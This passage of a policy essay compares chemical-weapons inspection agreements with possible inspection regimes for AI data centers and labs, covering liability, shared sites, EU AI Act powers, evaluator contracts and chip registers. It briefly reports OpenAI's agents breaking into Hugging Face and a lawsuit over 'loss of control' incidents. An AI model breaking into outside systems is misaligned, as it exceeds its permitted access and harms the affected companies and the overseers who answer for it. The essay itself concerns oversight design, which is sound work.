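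Liability for leaks is a weak point. Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW's Director-General must discipline staff who break the secrecy rules and may lift their immunity in serious cases, but the OPCW is not liable. A chemical company might accept that, but an AI lab whose weights an inspector had copied would want compensation for the loss, which the inspector couldn't afford to pay.

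A national regulator can act faster and doesn't need a treaty. That may be enough for a domestic safety law. But if two rival states agreed to limit training, neither would have much reason to trust the other's regulator to report its own country's companies.

A company can sign a contract with an outside evaluator within weeks, and some have. But the evaluator depends on the company for access and can't realistically pay for the damage from a serious leak. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is one of the best-funded evaluators. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, less than 0.01 per cent of the trillion-dollar valuations the largest labs are seeking. In the same month, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key to publicly available AI models and later probed METR's public systems,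 though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### When four firms share a site

The imaginary data center had one lab using all its chips and one company to deal with. Real sites can be more complicated. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle runs the computers, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI's customers are a further group of users.

Suppose a data center stands in Norway and the four firms come from four countries.

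| Firm | What it controls | Government best placed to compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian building owner | Doors, power meters and cooling | Norway |
| American cloud operator | Racks, chips and the job schedule | Norway for the equipment, the United States for records at head office |
| French lab | Training code, checkpoints and weights | France |
| Japanese customer | Its prompts, and any version of the AI model trained further on its data | Japan |

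Norway could sign an agreement for the data halls, which would let inspectors count chips and read the meters. They might learn that one job had used 30 million chip-hours, but they would need France's help to find out what the job was. France could sign a second agreement for the lab's records, though the lab might leave the job out and hope that nobody compared its records with those from the data halls.

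The two agreements should therefore use the same job numbers. The operator would deposit a hash of its schedule, and the lab would deposit a hash of its training records. Inspectors would then check that every large job in Norway appears in the lab's files. If a job is missing, the operator at least knows which customer paid for it.

If France hadn't joined the treaty, Norway couldn't compel the lab, but it could forbid the operator from running large jobs for customers who refuse inspection. The Convention puts similar pressure on non-members by barring members from trading Schedule 1 chemicals and most Schedule 2 chemicals with them.

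Responsibility for leaks is harder to divide. If an inspector at the operator's machines saw the Japanese customer's prompts, the customer would complain to the lab, the lab to the operator, and the operator to Norway. The simplest solution would be for Norwegian law to make one firm liable to the others first and let it recover the cost afterwards. The operator seems the best choice, since it runs the machines and already has a contract with the lab.

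### Laws and pledges at the end of 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards creating a regulator that can compel access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. For an evaluation, it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

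These articles give the Commission a strong right to ask, but they don't set the terms of access to a particular site in advance. The Commission states the purpose and deadline in each request. The articles also concern AI models and their documents, so they would be little help to an inspector who wanted to count chips in a data center. Article 92 does let the Commission hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting access, and those talks could eventually lead to standing terms.

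In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A company that must undergo an audit has to let an auditor in, but the two sides usually still have to work out which systems the auditor will see.

U.S. states can also sue AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. In one, that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A court can order a company to produce documents it would not show an auditor, but only after the alleged harm.

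The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't even give the government a right to ask. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external evaluator and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor sees.

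The companies have little time to do this carefully. On 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That left 28 days, less than a third of the time the Convention allows for a Schedule 2 agreement. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

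The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The dialogue could lead to a treaty on which site agreements could be based, but it doesn't give either country the right to inspect anything.

### What the evaluators' contracts fix

The most detailed access terms so far are in contracts between labs and evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company for a period instead of testing a finished AI model from outside.

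Two of the resulting agreements cover several of the same subjects as a facility agreement.

| Subject | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| What they may examine | Roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, AI models and periods |
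| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | What OpenAI withholds because of technical limits, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The METR terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access limits for Apollo, a research organisation that studies deception by AI models, come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

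Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to a facility agreement than OpenAI's with Apollo, because it opens a broad set of systems and names the exceptions. METR can probably investigate a new question without negotiating again. OpenAI ties Apollo's access to four claims, such as that training didn't reward its AI models for working against the company, so a question outside those claims would need a new agreement.

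The OPCW's template gives every site nearly the same main text, but neither contract works that way. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after its first review. This is a sensible way for a company to build trust with a new partner, but an evaluator must please the company to move up.

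OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November 2026: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes all four but notes that none is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An arms inspector would normally start with that kind of check, comparing what the site does with what it has declared. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. That is also useful, but OpenAI has a large say in which claims the evaluators test.

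The agreements are also short and limited. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, while a chemical facility agreement stays in force for as long as the site is subject to inspection. Transluce can't tell the public about results for AI models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a narrower subject than METR had proposed.

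**Conversations with staff.** Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A chemical host can insist on being present at interviews, but that right doesn't let it choose who is interviewed. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

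Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OPCW inspectors can also report refusals, but their reports go to an organisation that can demand an explanation, while readers of Apollo's report can only draw their own conclusions.

### What the power to withdraw does to an evaluation

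The ability to end a contract can benefit a company even if it never uses it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An OPCW inspector has less reason to worry about this, because a company that dislikes one report can't cancel the next inspection.

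That investigation was meant to last two days but took six, over three visits, partly because the researchers noticed gaps in the data. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the operation. The researchers could have held OpenAI to a list of records agreed before the attack, although nobody could have listed every relevant file for an incident of that kind.

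Financial ties between evaluators and labs can further weaken independence. The OPCW's member states pay for its inspections, whereas Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, for its evaluation. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess.

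Labs also have reason to worry about evaluators, because one who moves to a rival lab takes along knowledge that hashes and sealed rooms cannot protect. According to the Indian Express report, the measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The bar on simultaneous work seems better, since staff will probably say less if they know a colleague is listening.

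Contracts can at least improve quickly. In June 2026, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks, though Anthropic says this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that gave the company no veto over publication. But a company can weaken its next contract just as quickly, so other governments could hardly rely on one. Contracts are more useful as trials for a treaty. For instance, if METR finds that it can't assess a risk without seeing the model architecture, treaty negotiators will know not to put architecture on their own list of exclusions.

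### Building faster than the deadlines

The Convention's deadlines may be too slow for AI. xAI says it built Colossus, its data center in Memphis, in 122 days, initially with 100,000 Nvidia chips. It saved time by using an existing factory building, and a site built from the ground up usually takes much longer. But an AI treaty would have to account for fast builders too, especially if its deadlines gave companies a reason to hurry.

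Suppose a government declares such a site on the day work begins.

| Deadline for the agreement | Day on which it ends | Days the chips could run before then |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days from the declaration, as for the first Schedule 1 facilities | 180 | 58 |
| One year for the initial inspection, then 90 days, as for a Schedule 2 site | 455 | 333 |

In 333 days, the lab could finish three training runs of 90 days each. Inspectors could examine the records later only if the lab had kept them, and the agreement requiring it to keep them wouldn't exist yet.

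A treaty could instead require an agreement before the chips are switched on. Similarly, the Convention requires a government to describe a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before it begins operating. If the same rule applied to a data center built in 122 days, the government would have to declare it at least 58 days before construction began. After Iraq, the IAEA's Board also sought earlier notice, asking states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it.

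Waiting for an agreement could be expensive. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips would mean $4.8 million in lost rent a day, or $432 million over 90 days. Companies would press their governments to sign quickly, and the inspectorate could use that pressure to get better terms. But if the inspectorate had too few negotiators, it could cause the delay itself, and governments would then be tempted to let sites start without an agreement.

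A standard set of temporary terms would avoid most of this. The chips could start running on time, but inspectors would have broader access than they would normally need until the parties signed a site agreement, which would give the company a reason to finish the negotiations. The OPCW's transitional arrangements for weapons destruction plants show that inspectors can work under temporary terms, although those arrangements weren't meant as an incentive.

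### Keeping the chip register current

A chemical reactor may stay in place for decades, much longer than an AI chip lasts. If the operator of the 100,000-chip site replaced each chip after five years on average, and another 5 per cent failed every year, it would make 25,000 replacements a year, or about 480 a week.

If the serial numbers were in an ordinary attachment, each change would take four weeks to take effect. About 1,900 entries would be out of date at any time, almost twice the 1,000 replicas that the sampling clause was supposed to detect. Inspectors who found a wrong serial number wouldn't know whether a chip was missing or the paperwork was late. If the operator replaced a whole hall at once, more than 33,000 entries would be wrong. The MIRI draft treaty's 90-day updates would also be too slow, unless notices of individual changes were sent between updates.

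The host should update the register on the day it replaces a chip, and deposit a hash of the entry so that it can't backdate the change. The host doesn't need consent for this update, because inspectors can check the new entry against the rack.

The other AI clauses can be divided between the procedures that the chemical agreements use for changes.

| Who decides | AI clauses that fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
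| Both parties, with the approval of the other member states | Site boundary, right to go beyond the list, ban on taking weights away, minimum size of samples | A quiet change could defeat the inspection or expose the lab |
| Representatives of both parties, with four weeks to object | Types of log, network measurement points, equipment table, assumed chip efficiency, tolerance for repeated training | These depend on technology, but either side could abuse them |
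| The host alone | Serial numbers, rack map, contact details | Inspectors can check them on the next visit |
| The inspectorate alone | Frequency of visits, random draws, choice of tests | The host shouldn't be able to predict them |

Some technical clauses would be hard to keep current under the four-week procedure. If a lab updates its training software every two weeks, the tolerance for repeated training could be out of date before it took effect. The parties could agree on how to measure the tolerance rather than on a number, and let inspectors repeat the measurement after each update.

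Agreements for AI sites should define the host's working hours more carefully than the chemical agreements do. A data center runs day and night, so a host that offered access only from nine to five would be restricting inspectors for its own convenience. The main text should set minimum hours, which the host could extend but not shorten.

### How many sites would need one

The number of agreements depends mostly on how large a site must be to need one. Companies don't publish complete lists of their data centers, but dividing the world's total AI computing power by that minimum size gives an upper limit. Suppose the total equals 30 million H100s. This is a round figure for illustration, and the limit rises or falls in proportion to it.

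| Smallest site that needs an agreement | Highest possible number of sites | Inspectors needed for monthly visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 300 | 324 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3,000 | 3,240 |
| 16 H100s | 1,875,000 | About 2 million |

The last column assumes 18 inspector-days per visit (the 2024 average at Schedule 2 sites) and 200 working days a year per inspector.

The real numbers should be well below these limits, because many sites are larger than the threshold and some chips are in sites below it. For example, if half of the chips were in sites that averaged 300,000 H100s, there would be only 50 of these sites, and 54 inspectors could visit each one monthly. Even that would take 10,800 inspector-days a year, nearly five times what the OPCW used for all its industry inspections in 2024.

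Drafting would be a large task too. A team that needed 90 days for each agreement could finish four a year, so covering 300 sites in the first year would take 75 teams, and covering 3,000 would take 750. The OPCW has had almost three decades to handle only 257 Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites. Individual agreements look feasible for the largest sites but not for every site above 10,000 H100s, and they would be completely impractical at the MIRI draft's threshold of 16.

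### One rulebook for every site

These numbers are a good reason to use a single rulebook. Data centers are also more alike than chemical plants, since the same Nvidia rack may be installed in Norway or Texas. Governments could decide once how inspectors choose racks, test chips and compare hashes. No host could bargain for softer terms, and a new rule would apply everywhere on the same day. Most OPCW industry inspections probably work this way already.

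The evaluators' experience also supports common rules. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over "small improvements to access and scope" in his last week there, although Altman had already promised employee-like access. More than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' open letter on minimum conditions, which include control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. If every lab accepted the same conditions, evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate them in each contract.

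But a rulebook can only describe a typical site. It could entitle inspectors to read each hall's power meter, but it wouldn't show whether Hall B's meter includes the cooling pumps for Hall C, or which of the four firms in Norway has the key to a cage. The OPCW's lower-tier inspections are also a poor guide, since inspectors would need stronger rights at an AI site.

A rulebook with a short form for each data center would probably work better than either extreme. The form would list only what differs from the rulebook, such as the boundary, the measurement points, unusual equipment and the firm responsible for each door. If each form took two weeks, a team could finish 26 a year, and 12 teams could cover 300 sites in the first year instead of 75.

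For AI labs, a standard form would leave out most of what inspectors needed to know, because labs write much of their own training software and keep their records in different ways. There are also far fewer large labs than large data centers, so negotiators would have time to spend 90 days on each lab.
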